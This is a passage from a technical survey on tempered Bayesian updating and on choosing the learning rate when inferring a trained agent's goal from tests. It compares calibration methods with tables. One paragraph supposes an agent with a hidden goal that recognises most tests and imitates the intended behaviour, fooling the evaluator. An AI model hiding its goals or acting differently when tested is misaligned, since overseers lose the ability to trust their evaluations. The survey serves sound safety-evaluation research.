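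In regression, the main difficulty was the prior, which was centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for both the slope and the intercept. One of the true lines had a slope of −7 and an intercept of 10, so the posterior had to move a long way in ten measurements, and tempering slowed it down. At η = 0.4, the error with a correct model was 0.404, three times the error under Bayes' rule. An evaluator who starts out nearly sure that an agent has the intended goal could have the same problem.

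A loss that discounts outliers can also discard good data. One method treats an observation as an outlier if it is far from the current prediction, relative to the current uncertainty. In regression, the uncertainty shrank before the learner had found the right line, so the method began to reject accurate measurements. Even when the model was correct, its error was 0.938, seven times that of Bayes' rule. Barlas and colleagues avoided this by discounting outliers weakly at first and then more strongly on a fixed schedule, but the schedule has three settings to tune.

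They also chose η with some knowledge of each problem, setting it high in regression because the prior was poor and low in the drug problem because half the samples would be outliers. A real evaluator would not know either fact and might face a poor prior and outliers at once, which call for opposite changes to η.

If the expected information gain per test does not fall as testing proceeds, the model may be wrong, and an evaluator could check this without knowing the truth. In location finding with the ordinary procedure, the expected gain fell after about the 21st test when the model was correct, but with outliers it had not fallen by the end of the 30 tests. However, this warning sign would not appear if the evaluator had become certain of a wrong goal on a short list, because the expected gain would then be close to zero.

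### Coverage and accuracy at different learning rates

Abdulsamad and colleagues studied two problems in which they could calculate the posterior and the robust criterion exactly. The first is fitting a straight line when the noise has heavier tails than the normal distribution the experimenter assumes. The second is the A/B test described earlier, which compares two variants' success rates. Each variant's rate shifts randomly from one experiment to the next, but the experimenter assumes that participants succeed independently at a fixed rate. The participants in one experiment therefore reveal less about the long-run rate than the experimenter assumes.

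In 10,000 simulated experiments, credible sets from Bayes' rule contained the true values much less often than they should have. Coverage improved as η fell, and at low η some sets contained the true values more often than stated. These results are direct evidence that tempering the update can reduce overconfidence, but they don't address the choice of tests.

They also measured the error of the posterior mean, using random tests and tests chosen by the robust criterion:

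| η | Regression: random / chosen | A/B test: random / chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 / 0.257 | 0.109 / 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 / 0.256 | 0.098 / 0.089 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 / 0.253 | 0.090 / 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 / 0.250 | 0.090 / 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 / 0.247 | 0.101 / 0.075 |

In regression, choosing the tests at η = 1 cut the error by 62%, and lowering η to 0.056 cut the remaining error by only 4%. In the A/B test, choosing the allocation at η = 1 made almost no difference, but lowering η to 0.115 reduced the error by a third. Both the update and the allocation contributed to that reduction, since the same change in η reduced the error by only 17% with a random allocation.

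The A/B test simulation favors tempering because it draws the true success rates from the experimenter's prior. Giving the prior more weight is therefore relatively safe, unlike in the regression problem of Barlas and colleagues.

### A variant with no participants

The full results for 100 participants show the error as well as the allocation under each criterion:

| η | Robust criterion: participants in first variant | Error | Gibbs criterion: participants in first variant | Error |
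|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.106 | 42 | 0.106 |
| 0.527 | 33 | 0.091 | 43 | 0.095 |
| 0.278 | 18 | 0.075 | 42 | 0.083 |
| 0.147 | 0 | 0.071 | 39 | 0.076 |
| 0.077 | 0 | 0.072 | 37 | 0.079 |
| 0.041 | 0 | 0.081 | 35 | 0.093 |
| 0.022 | 0 | 0.098 | 33 | 0.112 |
| 0.011 | 0 | 0.120 | 30 | 0.132 |

The Gibbs columns use the original version of that criterion, and the revised version might lead to different choices. Under both criteria, the error is lowest at η = 0.147, and at η = 0.011 it is higher than with no tempering.

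The robust criterion has the lower average error at every η below 1, even when it assigns nobody to the first variant. In that case, the experimenter estimates that variant's success rate from the prior alone. This works well on average because the simulation draws the true rates from that prior. If the prior for the first variant were wrong, the experiment could not reveal it, and average error in a simulation with a correct prior does not measure this risk. An evaluator of a trained agent could take the same risk by dropping a whole kind of test and relying on a prior belief about what the agent would have done.

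Some of the difficulties in these studies are computational and would not arise with a short list of goals. For continuous problems, researchers usually have to estimate the criteria from random samples. Barlas and colleagues found that in regression, the sampling efficiency of their estimate for the power posterior was 97% with η = 0.8 but only about 32% with η = 0.4. When Abdulsamad and colleagues used sampling in a larger regression problem, a simple search for the best test fell about 10% short of the best possible value.

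### What a study of a missing goal would measure

All these simulations have continuous unknowns, and the learner's model always includes the right values. Most of the modeling errors are in the noise. The outliers most resemble a systematic error in the agent's behavior because they all shift the outcome in one direction, but the model still contains the true process once they are removed. None of the simulations uses a discrete list that omits the right answer, so they can't show whether tempering helps an evaluator whose list lacks the agent's goal.

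Prediction error would be a poor main measure for such a study. Suppose an agent presses a button half the time and the listed hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6. One evaluator is certain of 0.6, while another is undecided and predicts 0.5. The root-mean-square error that Barlas and colleagues use compares a random draw from the prediction with a random draw from the truth. For the certain evaluator, the two differ with probability

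0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5,

and for the undecided one the probability is also 0.5. Both therefore have an error of √0.5 = 0.71, although one of them is certain of a false hypothesis. Their log-losses differ by only 0.02 nats per test.

Which method ranks higher can also depend on the measure. In the drug problem with outliers, score matching does better than Bayes' rule on maximum mean discrepancy (0.367 against 0.516) but worse on root-mean-square error (3.03 against 1.92), which penalizes wide predictions.

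A simulation study in which the true goal is missing from the list should record how often a listed goal passes 99% posterior probability, and after how many tests. It should also record when a check against the agent's behavior first shows a mismatch with the leading goal's predictions. Tempering is useful if the mismatch tends to appear before the evaluator becomes certain. The study would also have to run the same procedures with the true goal on the list, to measure how many extra tests tempering requires.

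The study would also need to count how often each procedure runs a test that could expose the missing goal. The criteria never favor such a test if all the listed goals predict the same result, but if one goal predicts a different result, tempering might keep that goal probable enough for the evaluator to run the test. Averaging over both cases could hide a benefit in one of them.

To separate the effects of the update and the choice of tests, researchers should pair every update with every selection rule, including Bayes' rule with random tests. They should fix the learning rate η before the simulation draws the agent's true goal. They would also need many runs. If tempering reduced the rate of false certainty from 15% to 5%, 20 runs of each method would be expected to show 3 cases without tempering and 1 with it, a difference that could easily be chance, while 1,000 runs of each would show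 about 150 and 50. In location finding, a single run took Barlas and colleagues about 12 hours or more, so they tried only one learning rate. With a short list of goals, a run takes very little computation, so researchers could try many rates with thousands of simulated agents.

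## Methods for choosing the learning rate from data

An evaluator can estimate η from the test results instead of setting it by judgment. SafeBayes does this by scoring predictions one at a time. Other methods have different aims and can give very different values of η for the same data.

One small example is enough to compare most of these methods. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate an agent's average time to finish a level and assumes that the times are normally distributed with variance 1, but the real variance is 2. Across many repeated series of n tests, the observed average would have a variance of 2/n (the sampling variance). With a flat prior, the power posterior is centered on the observed average and has a variance of 1/(ηn), which equals the sampling variance at η = 0.5. At η = 1 the posterior is too narrow, and a 95% credible interval contains the true average only 83% of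 the time.

### Matching the information from one observation

*Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (Holmes and Walker, 2017) compares two experiments. In the first, the data come from the real process and the analyst updates with learning rate η. In the second, the data come from the best-fitting hypothesis and the analyst uses Bayes' rule. Holmes and Walker argue that the analyst should expect to learn the same amount from a single observation in both experiments, and they choose the η that makes this true.

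They measure learning by the Fisher divergence, which compares slopes. At each parameter value, take the slope of the log posterior minus the slope of the log prior, square it, and average over the prior. For a power posterior this difference is η times the slope of the log-likelihood, so the gain is proportional to η². The condition then gives

η = √(expected gain under the best-fitting hypothesis / expected gain under the real process),

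with both gains calculated at η = 1. The analyst estimates the first from the fitted model and the second from the data.

In the timing example, let D be the average squared distance between the true average and the values in the prior. The formula becomes

η = √((1 + D)/(2 + D)).

The method never lowers η to 0.5. If the prior is tightly concentrated on the true average, D is near 0 and η is 0.71. If the prior is centered there but has a standard deviation of 10, D is 100 and η is 0.995, which is practically Bayes' rule. With a wide prior, most of the measured gain comes from the distance between the observation and the prior's values, and the extra noise adds little to that distance.

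The same happens in one of Holmes and Walker's own examples. They fit a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean, to counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44. With their prior, the formula gives η = 0.68, but matching the sampling variance would require η = 3.33/14.44 = 0.23.

### Matching the spread of the estimate

In 2019, Lyddon, Holmes and Walker proposed choosing the learning rate η so that the posterior has a similar spread to a large set of bootstrap estimates. To get each estimate, they give the observations random weights and find the parameter value with the smallest weighted loss. In large samples, these estimates vary as much as the unweighted estimate would over repeated experiments, even if the model is wrong.

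The analyst does not need to run the bootstrap, because the answer depends on two quantities. J is the average curvature of the loss at the best-fitting value, and I is the variance of the loss's slope there from one observation to the next. With the log-loss and a correct model, they are equal. For a single unknown parameter in a large sample,

posterior variance = 1/(ηnJ)

sampling variance = I/(nJ²)

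and the two agree when η = J/I. In the timing example the loss is (x − θ)²/2, where x is the observed time and θ the average. Then J is 1, I is 2, and η is 0.5.

With several parameters, J and I are matrices. Wu and Martin give the rule of Lyddon and co-authors as

η = tr(J I⁻¹ J)/tr(J),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, minimizes a weighted Fisher divergence between the sampling distribution and the posterior, which leads to

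η = tr(JM)/tr(IM).

The analyst chooses the weight matrix M. With equal weights, the learning rate is tr(J)/tr(I), which is never larger than the value from the earlier rule, so the posterior is at least as wide. With M = J⁻¹, the rule also minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the sampling distribution to the posterior. For a single parameter, every choice of M gives J/I again.

All these formulas, including the information-matching one, use derivatives with respect to the unknown parameter. An evaluator can apply them to a press rate or to the noise level β, but not to a list of separate goals, because derivatives aren't defined there.

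### Matching the stated coverage

Syring and Martin, also in 2019, tuned η until credible sets contain the right value as often as they should. Wu and Martin describe the procedure, which for a 95% set goes like this:

1. Estimate the best-fitting value from the actual data, and draw many bootstrap data sets.
2. For the current η, compute the 95% credible set from each bootstrap data set.
3. Count the share of these sets that contain the estimate from step 1.
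4. Lower η if the share is below 95% and raise it if the share is above. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps until η settles.

In the timing example, the share at η = 1 is about 83%, so the method lowers η to 0.5. The actual data stand in for the real process, so the analyst does not need to know what is wrong with the model.

The method is slow because it needs a posterior for every bootstrap data set. When Onizuka applied it to the publication counts of 915 biochemists, it took 26 minutes, while the spread-matching formulas took less than 2 seconds. The chosen η also depends on the stated level, so an analyst who wants both 80% and 95% sets may end up with two different posteriors for the same data.

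### The methods compared

Wu and Martin tested SafeBayes and all of these methods except Onizuka's later one on simulated data. In a case like the timing example, every method did well when the model slightly understated the variance. As the error grew, coverage fell quickly for SafeBayes and information matching but stayed at 95% for the other two.

They then simulated a regression with four predictors. The model assumes constant noise, but the real noise depends on the first predictor. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 when that predictor is in its top 5%. Over the middle 90%, the standard deviation is 0.5 in the mild version, 0.25 in the medium one and 0.1 in the severe one, and it is lower still in the bottom 5%. The table shows how often the 95% credible set for all the coefficients contained the true values, over 1,000 data sets, with 100 and 400 observations.

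| Version | Coverage matching | SafeBayes | Information matching | Spread matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% / 95% | 94% / 94% | 93% / 94% | 89% / 94% |
| Medium | 95% / 94% | 90% / 89% | 89% / 88% | 76% / 88% |
| Severe | 98% / 95% | 87% / 84% | 80% / 81% | 38% / 69% |

Spread matching, here the rule of Lyddon and co-authors, chose an average η of 2.45 in the severe version with 100 observations. It therefore narrowed a posterior that was already too narrow. The rule needs the inverse of I, which is probably hard to estimate when only about five observations in a hundred are very noisy. Onizuka's rule with equal weights does not use that inverse. In a similar simulation with 100 observations, its coverage was 92%, against 45% for the older rule. (The paper describes the noise of the mild version, but the learning rates it reports fit the severe one.)

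Heavy-tailed noise did much less harm. Spread matching had coverage between 81% and 94%, and the other three methods stayed between 94% and 97%.

None of the methods worked in the last comparison. The analyst uses a logistic model to relate the change in a patient's measurement to whether the patient reports feeling better, and wants to estimate the threshold at which both answers are equally likely. The true curve is not logistic. In the most severe version of this mismatch, coverage was 73% to 75% with 100 patients and fell to 23% to 29% with 400.

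These methods adjust the posterior's width around the model's best-fitting threshold, which in this case is not the true one. With 400 patients, the typical error was about 0.5, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 to either side. More data narrowed the intervals without centering them on the true threshold.

Wu and Martin then replaced the log-loss with the number of patients that a threshold misclassifies. By definition, the true threshold is the one with the lowest expected loss. With this loss, coverage matching achieved coverage of 93% to 97% in every setting, although its intervals were almost three times as long in the most severe version with 400 patients. SafeBayes kept η near 1 and had coverage of 59% to 83%. The two other methods cannot use this loss because it changes in jumps. The choice of η therefore mattered only after the loss targeted the right quantity. Wu and Martin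 acknowledge that coverage matching had no formal proof at the time.

### Tuning η by prediction

An evaluator could also hold out some test results and choose the η whose posterior predicts them best. In *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) distinguish two ways of scoring the held-out results. Summing the log-loss of each result separately measures prediction. Taking the log-loss of all the results jointly measures parameter estimation, because a large held-out set nearly determines the best-fitting parameter value, and the set's joint probability is high only if the posterior gave that value a high density.

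With unlimited held-out data and a flat prior, the joint score in the timing example selects

η = 1/(n × (observed average − true average)²).

The denominator averages 2, as it should, but varies greatly by chance. The chosen η is below 0.38 in a quarter of cases and above 4.9 in another quarter. Lee and colleagues give η a posterior. They prove that under the joint score this posterior stays spread out however many results the analyst holds out. Under the separate scores it normally narrows to a single value, but that value can be zero or infinity.

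McLatchie and colleagues argue that tuning η for prediction has little theoretical benefit. Besides the theorem described earlier, they report a simulation of 1,000 data sets from a correct normal model, with η varied from 0.01 to 100. Above a threshold that fell as the data accumulated, predictive accuracy barely changed, so no value was clearly best. They also chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. In small samples this method mostly selected either zero, which uses the prior alone, or infinity, which uses only the best-fitting value. If infinity has any chance of being selected, the chosen η has infinite variance, and they call the optimization ill-defined.

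Setting η = ∞ is not a safe default either. An agent that fetches the coin in 70% of levels has a 2.7% chance of missing it in the first three. An evaluator with η = ∞ would then predict that the agent never fetches the coin.

The timing example shows a further problem. When an evaluator predicts the next time, the uncertainty about the average adds to the assumed noise, so the predicted variance is 1 + 1/(ηn). These are the results for 100 tests:

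| η | Predicted variance (real value 2) | Expected log-loss above the best possible (nats) | Coverage of the 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.158 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.154 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.005 | nearly 100% |

Lowering η from 1 to 0.5 corrects the interval but hardly affects the predictions. The predictions become good only at about η = 1/n, where doubt about the average makes up for the missing noise. At that point the interval for the average is seven times as wide as it should be, and all 100 tests count as one. (This does not contradict the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues, which covers values of η that either stay within a fixed range above zero or fall more slowly than 1/n.)

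Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, temper the predictions. They keep the ordinary posterior, raise the predictive density for each parameter value to the power η, and rescale the result. A normal density with variance 1, raised to the power 0.5, has the shape of a normal density with variance 2, so η = 0.5 now corrects the predictions. They choose η with a bootstrap similar to Syring and Martin's, but aim for correct coverage of future observations.

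### Learning rates that shrink as data accumulate

Ray and colleagues studied how the chosen η changes with sample size. They simulated a regression with normal noise of variance 1, and the model fixes the noise variance at that value. In the misspecified version, the model omits a predictor that adds another 1 to the variance, so the assumed variance is again half the real one. They drew up to 1,000 data sets at each of three sizes (100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations).

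| Method | Correct model | Predictor omitted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Settles at a constant | Settles at a constant |
| Leave-one-out squared error | Settles at a constant | Settles at a constant |
| Bayesian cross-validation (leave-one-out log-loss) | About half infinite, the rest fall like 1/n^0.63 | Falls like 1/n^1.04 |
| Squared error on a held-out 30% | About half infinite, the rest fall like 1/n^0.63 | About half infinite, the rest fall like 1/n^0.61 |

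Bayesian cross-validation drives η toward zero at a rate of about 1/n because, as in the timing example, it scores whole predicted distributions, and a very small η widens them. Squared error does not depend on the width of a prediction, so η affects it only by changing how strongly the prior pulls on the estimate. Neither score measures whether the posterior has the right width.

If η falls more slowly than 1/n, the effective number of tests, ηn, grows without limit. Ray and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting estimate and keeps narrowing. If η falls like 1/n, as it does in the coarsened posterior, the effective number of tests stops growing and the prior keeps its influence. In Ray and colleagues' counterexamples, the limiting posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior.

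The second threshold, 1/√n, concerns the posterior mean. The prior shifts the mean away from the best-fitting estimate by an amount proportional to 1/(ηn), while the estimate's own sampling error is proportional to 1/√n. The shift becomes negligible relative to the sampling error only if η falls more slowly than 1/√n.

Suppose the timing evaluator runs 10,000 tests, the true average is 1, and the prior is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The thresholds are around 0.0001 and 0.01, and the sampling error is 0.014. The prior pulls the posterior mean toward 0 by 0.001 at η = 0.1, by 0.01 at η = 0.01 and by 0.09 at η = 0.001. At η = 0.001 the posterior standard deviation is 0.30, so a 95% interval still contains the true average, but the posterior mean alone is off by about six times the sampling error.

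The rapid fall did not appear in real data. Ray and colleagues drew samples from a 1988 survey of 28,155 men's wages and fitted a standard wage equation, with and without some of its terms. Bayesian cross-validation always chose an infinite η, and SafeBayes, which allows at most 1, nearly always chose a value close to 1. This would make sense if the models assumed at least as much noise as the wages had, because wider predictions would not have helped.

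### When one learning rate is not enough

Even a perfect method can choose only one learning rate. In an example from Onizuka, an analyst estimates two averages and assumes a variance of 1 for both, but the real variances are 1 and 5. The right learning rate is therefore η = 1 for the first average and η = 0.2 for the second. The table shows the coverage of separate 95% intervals for the two averages in large samples.

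| Rule | η | First average | Second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 0.6 | 98.9% | 74% |
| Onizuka, equal weights | 0.33 | 99.9% | 87% |
| Lowest η that either average needs | 0.2 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Good joint coverage can hide overconfidence about a single coefficient that the model gets wrong. In the severe version of Wu and Martin's regression, the sampling variance of the first coefficient is 3.7 times what the model assumes, while the model is right about the variances of the other three. Coverage matching gave an η of 0.53, and the joint set for all four coefficients had 95% coverage. At that η, in large samples, a separate 95% interval contains the true value only about 84% of the time for the first coefficient and 99% of the time for each of the others.

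Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, state the general condition. One η can match the whole sampling distribution only if I is a multiple of J, so that the model misjudges the evidence by the same factor in every direction. They therefore leave η alone and correct the posterior afterward. The analyst draws values from the posterior, estimates the sampling covariance from I and J, and moves each draw:

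corrected draw = estimate + Ω × (draw − posterior mean)

The matrix Ω stretches or shrinks each direction by the amount required. For the two averages with η = 1, it leaves the first coordinate unchanged and stretches the second by a factor of √5 (about 2.24). With η = 0.2, it shrinks the first by the same factor and leaves the second unchanged. Both values of η give the same result, and Tamano and Tomo prove that this holds in large samples for every η in a fixed range above zero.

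The correction was tested on 200 simulated data sets with clustered observations and outliers, using 20 learning rates (η) from 0.01 to 100. As η rose, the coverage of the uncorrected 95% intervals fell from 100% to 10.5%. The coverage of the corrected intervals stayed between 96.5% and 97.0%.

However, this coverage is for the value that best fits the loss and the prior together. In the simulation, the prior pulled that value down to 0.82, although the coefficient that generated the data was 2. The corrected intervals were about 0.19 wide, so any interval that contained 0.82 was far from 2.

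The correction also needs parameters that vary continuously, so it cannot be applied to a list of separate goals. Those goals can still need different learning rates, since the central condition can set a much lower limit on η for one rival than for another. An evaluator cannot simply use a different rate for each pair, because the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, and separately tempered odds generally break this rule.

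## Choosing the learning rate when testing a trained agent

Most methods for setting η start from a finished data set, but an evaluator of a trained agent needs a value before the first result, because η affects which goals stay plausible and therefore which test comes next. Barlas and colleagues remark that very few selection methods suit experiments that start without data, and they kept η fixed throughout each of their own experiments. An evaluator can recompute the posterior later with a different η but cannot go back and choose different tests. Revising η late also makes it easy to pick the value that gives a convenient answer, so the evaluator should settle the rule for choosing η in advance.

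The results are also unusual because there may be only a few dozen, the evaluator chooses each test in response to earlier ones, and repeated runs of one agent in the same situation tend to give similar results.

The agent may also recognize that it is in a test and behave differently, which no value of η corrects. Suppose an agent with the intended goal takes some action in 95% of tests, and one with a hidden goal takes it in 5%. If the hidden-goal agent recognizes 80% of the tests and then imitates the intended behavior, it takes the action 77% of the time. An evaluator who still assumes the 5% rate will see the log-odds move toward the intended goal by an average of 1.6 nats per test, or 0.24 nats with η = 0.15, and will eventually become certain of the wrong goal in both cases. If the evaluator instead assumes the 77% rate for a hidden-goal agent, the log-odds move toward the hidden goal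 by an average of 0.19 nats per test.

For the other difficulties, an evaluator can derive η from the correlation between runs, from a limit on how wrong the behavior model may be, or from trials on agents whose goals are known.

### Twenty runs that count as three

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 20 times in each of several scenarios. In one scenario, a low ceiling above the ledge may make the agent miss the coin in most runs, whatever its goal. The hypotheses don't account for the ceiling, so Bayes' rule treats each miss as a separate piece of evidence. Correlation between runs needs correcting only when the hypotheses don't explain it, so no correction is needed if every run comes out the same because the hypothesis predicts that outcome with near certainty.

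If m runs have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their total evidence is larger than for independent runs by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Setting η to 1/6.7, or about 0.15, gives the log-odds the same average and variance as three independent runs would.

| Runs in the scenario | η at a correlation of 0.3 | Equivalent independent runs |
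|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.3 |

The last column never exceeds 1/0.3 = 3.3, so further repetitions are soon almost no help in telling the goals apart. η also depends heavily on the correlation. For 20 runs, it is 0.34 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.10 at 0.5. If the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the correlation is 1 and the 20 runs count as one. An evaluator needs results from many scenarios to estimate the correlation, and at the start those can only come from earlier agents.

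If the number of runs varies between scenarios, the evaluator should compute η separately for each scenario rather than use a single η for the whole record. One run in a new scenario should get η = 1, even if the evaluator has already run another scenario 20 times. The evaluator should recompute the posterior whenever a scenario gets more runs. The formula is close to Miller and Dunson's rule for the coarsened posterior, applied to one scenario at a time.

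The alternative is to put the correlation into the likelihood. Each hypothesis then specifies an average rate and how much that rate varies between scenarios, usually with a beta distribution. Suppose a coin-seeker fetches the coin 75% of the time on average and other agents 25%, again with a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the evidence, in nats, for "seek the coin" from 20 runs in one scenario.

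| Coins fetched in 20 runs | Independent runs, η = 1 | Independent runs, η = 0.15 | Correlation in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 17.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Tempering removes most of the exaggeration, but it gives mixed results somewhat too much weight and unanimous results too little. The direct model is better if the evaluator has a reasonable estimate of the correlation. The direct model also improves the choice of tests, because the expected information gain from another run in an old scenario falls as runs accumulate there. With one fixed η, another run in the old scenario looks as informative as a run in a new one whenever the hypotheses give both the same probabilities. However, tempering is easier to add to an existing procedure and does not require a distribution for the variation.

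Both corrections are too small if the agent has habits that affect every scenario. For example, 200 runs split evenly across ten scenarios count as about 30 independent runs if the correlation is 0.3 within scenarios and zero between them. If runs in different scenarios also have a correlation of 0.05, the 200 runs count as only about 13.

Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated an A/B test whose participants are correlated in the same way, and the error was lowest at η = 0.147. Its closeness to 0.15 means little, because the best value depends on the size of the groups, the strength of the correlation and the prior.

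Correcting for correlation also leaves errors in the average untouched, such as the CoinRun evaluator's low estimate of accidental pick-ups.

### How wrong a behavior model can be

Research on reward inference has studied errors of this kind, usually when a machine tries to infer a person's reward. There too, the observer needs a model of how rewards lead to behavior, and that model is wrong.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, with continuous actions, for any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in Kullback-Leibler divergence but whose reward the observer infers badly. The squared error is more than half of the largest possible squared distance between two rewards, even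 though every observed action is the demonstrator's most probable one. The proof changes the demonstrator's behavior at exactly the observed actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result holds when the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, where the constant c measures the strength of the curvature. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the real behavior and the model. Tests of this relationship used small grid worlds, where simulated demonstrators underestimated randomness or were short-sighted, and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also used Lunar Lander play from 10 people. In every case, a more accurate behavior model went with a more accurate reward.

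Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards with very similar parameters can rank all policies in opposite orders, and two with very different parameters can rank them the same way. They also note that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, while in practice many rewards usually fit the data equally well. Under their stricter standard, a behavior model tolerates a given error only if every reward the observer could infer ranks policies similarly to the true reward.

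A short list of goals is easier to analyze than a continuous range of rewards. Suppose two goals give an action probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The wrong goal can fit better than the right one only if the right goal's hypothesis is off by at least 0.83 nats per test, which is the divergence between that hypothesis and an agent that takes the action half the time. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.42, an error of about 0.016 nats is enough. Small errors do little harm on tests where the goals make very different predictions. The error was large in the CoinRun example, where the agent picks up the coin in 59.13% of levels and the "run right" hypothesis predicts 5%, a divergence of 1.1 nats.

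Some errors reverse the evidence. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines observers who are wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper cannot judge a cheaper package on its merits, and a robot learns from the shopper's choice that people value flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst possible one and updates strongly toward the opposite of the true reward. The same could happen in the ledge test if the ledge is too high for the agent to reach. Every ignored coin would then count 2.94 nats against "seek the coin", and tempering would shrink that number without changing its sign.

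A better behavior model would help more than a smaller η. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference that uses the right model of a person's irrationality with inference that always assumes the Boltzmann rule. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the type of irrationality affected it. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried both adding detail to behavior models by hand and learning the models from data. But Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both the behavior model and the reward from the same record if its only guide is a preference for simple explanations. The evaluator needs other information, such as the behavior of agents whose goals are known.

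### Setting a budget for the error

If the evaluator cannot improve the behavior model, they can state how wrong it may be and derive η from that. In the game against nature, Abdulsamad and colleagues limit the opponent to a budget, the largest average divergence from the evaluator's model. The budget determines the price β, which is the value that maximizes

robust expected information gain − β × budget,

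and η = β/(1 + β) as before.

Few people have an intuition for a budget in nats, but in a simple case it translates into a reliability. Suppose a test has two outcomes, the goals start at even odds, and the evaluator assumes that an agent does what its goal predicts 95% of the time. The opponent's best strategy is to lower this reliability equally for both goals. If the evaluator names the lowest reliability they consider possible, then

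η = log-odds of the lowest reliability / log-odds of the assumed reliability.

| Lowest reliability considered | Budget (nats) | η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.83 nats, the evaluator learns nothing. This is reasonable because an error of that size is just enough to make the wrong goal fit as well as the right one.

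The CoinRun evaluator assumes that an agent that just runs right picks up the coin by accident 5% of the time. If the real rate is 55.5%, the "run right" hypothesis is off by 1.0 nats. If the coin-seeking hypothesis has no error and both kinds of agent are equally common, the average error is 0.5 nats, and an evaluator who budgets for it correctly should set η to 0.17. Each level then raises the log-probability of the right goal by 0.07 nats on average, whereas at η = 1 a level lowers it by 0.25 nats.

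That average combines two kinds of agent with different results. For an agent that runs right, the log-probability of the right goal still falls by 0.06 nats in the first level, and it falls further with more levels. The budget protects the evaluator on average over the goals in a single test, which is not enough for an evaluator who tests one agent many times.

A fixed budget also becomes too strict as the evaluator grows more confident. At even odds, the opponent needs 0.83 nats to make the test with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 worthless. Once the evaluator is 95% sure of one goal, 0.13 nats is enough. An evaluator who kept allowing 0.14 nats per test would then have to set η to 0. Converting the budget into η once, at the start, seems more sensible, although the game does not justify keeping that value over a series of tests.

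The evaluator still needs a basis for setting the size of the budget. Records of earlier agents in the same scenarios would show how far off the usual behavior model tends to be. But if the evaluator also knows those agents' goals, they can use the records to test the whole procedure.

### Calibrating on agents with known goals

Suppose an evaluator has a collection of agents whose goals they know, because someone trained the agents to have those goals and checked the result. The evaluator can then find out how often the procedure becomes certain of a wrong goal:

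1. Choose the grid of learning rates, the limit on false certainty and the maximum number of tests before looking at any results.
2. For each agent, delete its true goal from the list.
3. Run the complete adaptive procedure on the agent at each η, including the choice of tests and the rule for stopping.
4. Record whether any remaining goal reaches a probability of 99%.
5. Keep the largest η at which this happens in no more than the chosen share of agents, for example 5%.
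6. Put the true goals back on the list, repeat the runs, and count how many extra tests this η requires.

Calibration on known agents is a proposal assembled from existing parts, not an established method. Among the general selection methods, it most resembles coverage matching, which Wu and Martin found to be the most reliable. It differs in using new agents instead of resampled data, and in counting certainty about the best-fitting goal as an error when the true goal is missing from the candidates.

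Bobu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they built a detector for corrections that a robot could not explain. They told people which feature of the robot's movement to correct, so they knew whether the robot could represent it. They then recorded the distribution of the robot's β estimates for corrections it could explain and for those it could not, and used the two distributions to interpret later corrections.

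A small example shows what the calibration would measure. An evaluator can run up to 20 tests to decide between two goals that start out equally likely. One goal predicts that the agent will take a certain action with probability 0.75, and the other predicts 0.25. If the agent's true goal is on the list, it takes the action with exactly the probability that goal predicts. If its true goal is missing from the list, it takes the action half the time.

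| η | Goal missing: false certainty within 20 tests | Goal listed: 99% on the right goal within 20 tests | Goal listed: average number of tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 94% | 10 |
| 0.75 | 38% | 92% | 12 |
| 0.6 | 23% | 85% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 69% | 18 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 48% | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 23% | 28 |

If the rate of false certainty may be at most 5%, the evaluator would choose η = 0.4. This lowers the rate from 53% to 2%, but the evaluator needs more than twice as many tests when the list is right, and about half of those cases end without a verdict. Whether the trade is good depends on how much harm a false verdict would do. The table also shows that η = 0.4 would produce false certainty far more often with 200 tests than with 20, so the calibration must include the real limit on tests.

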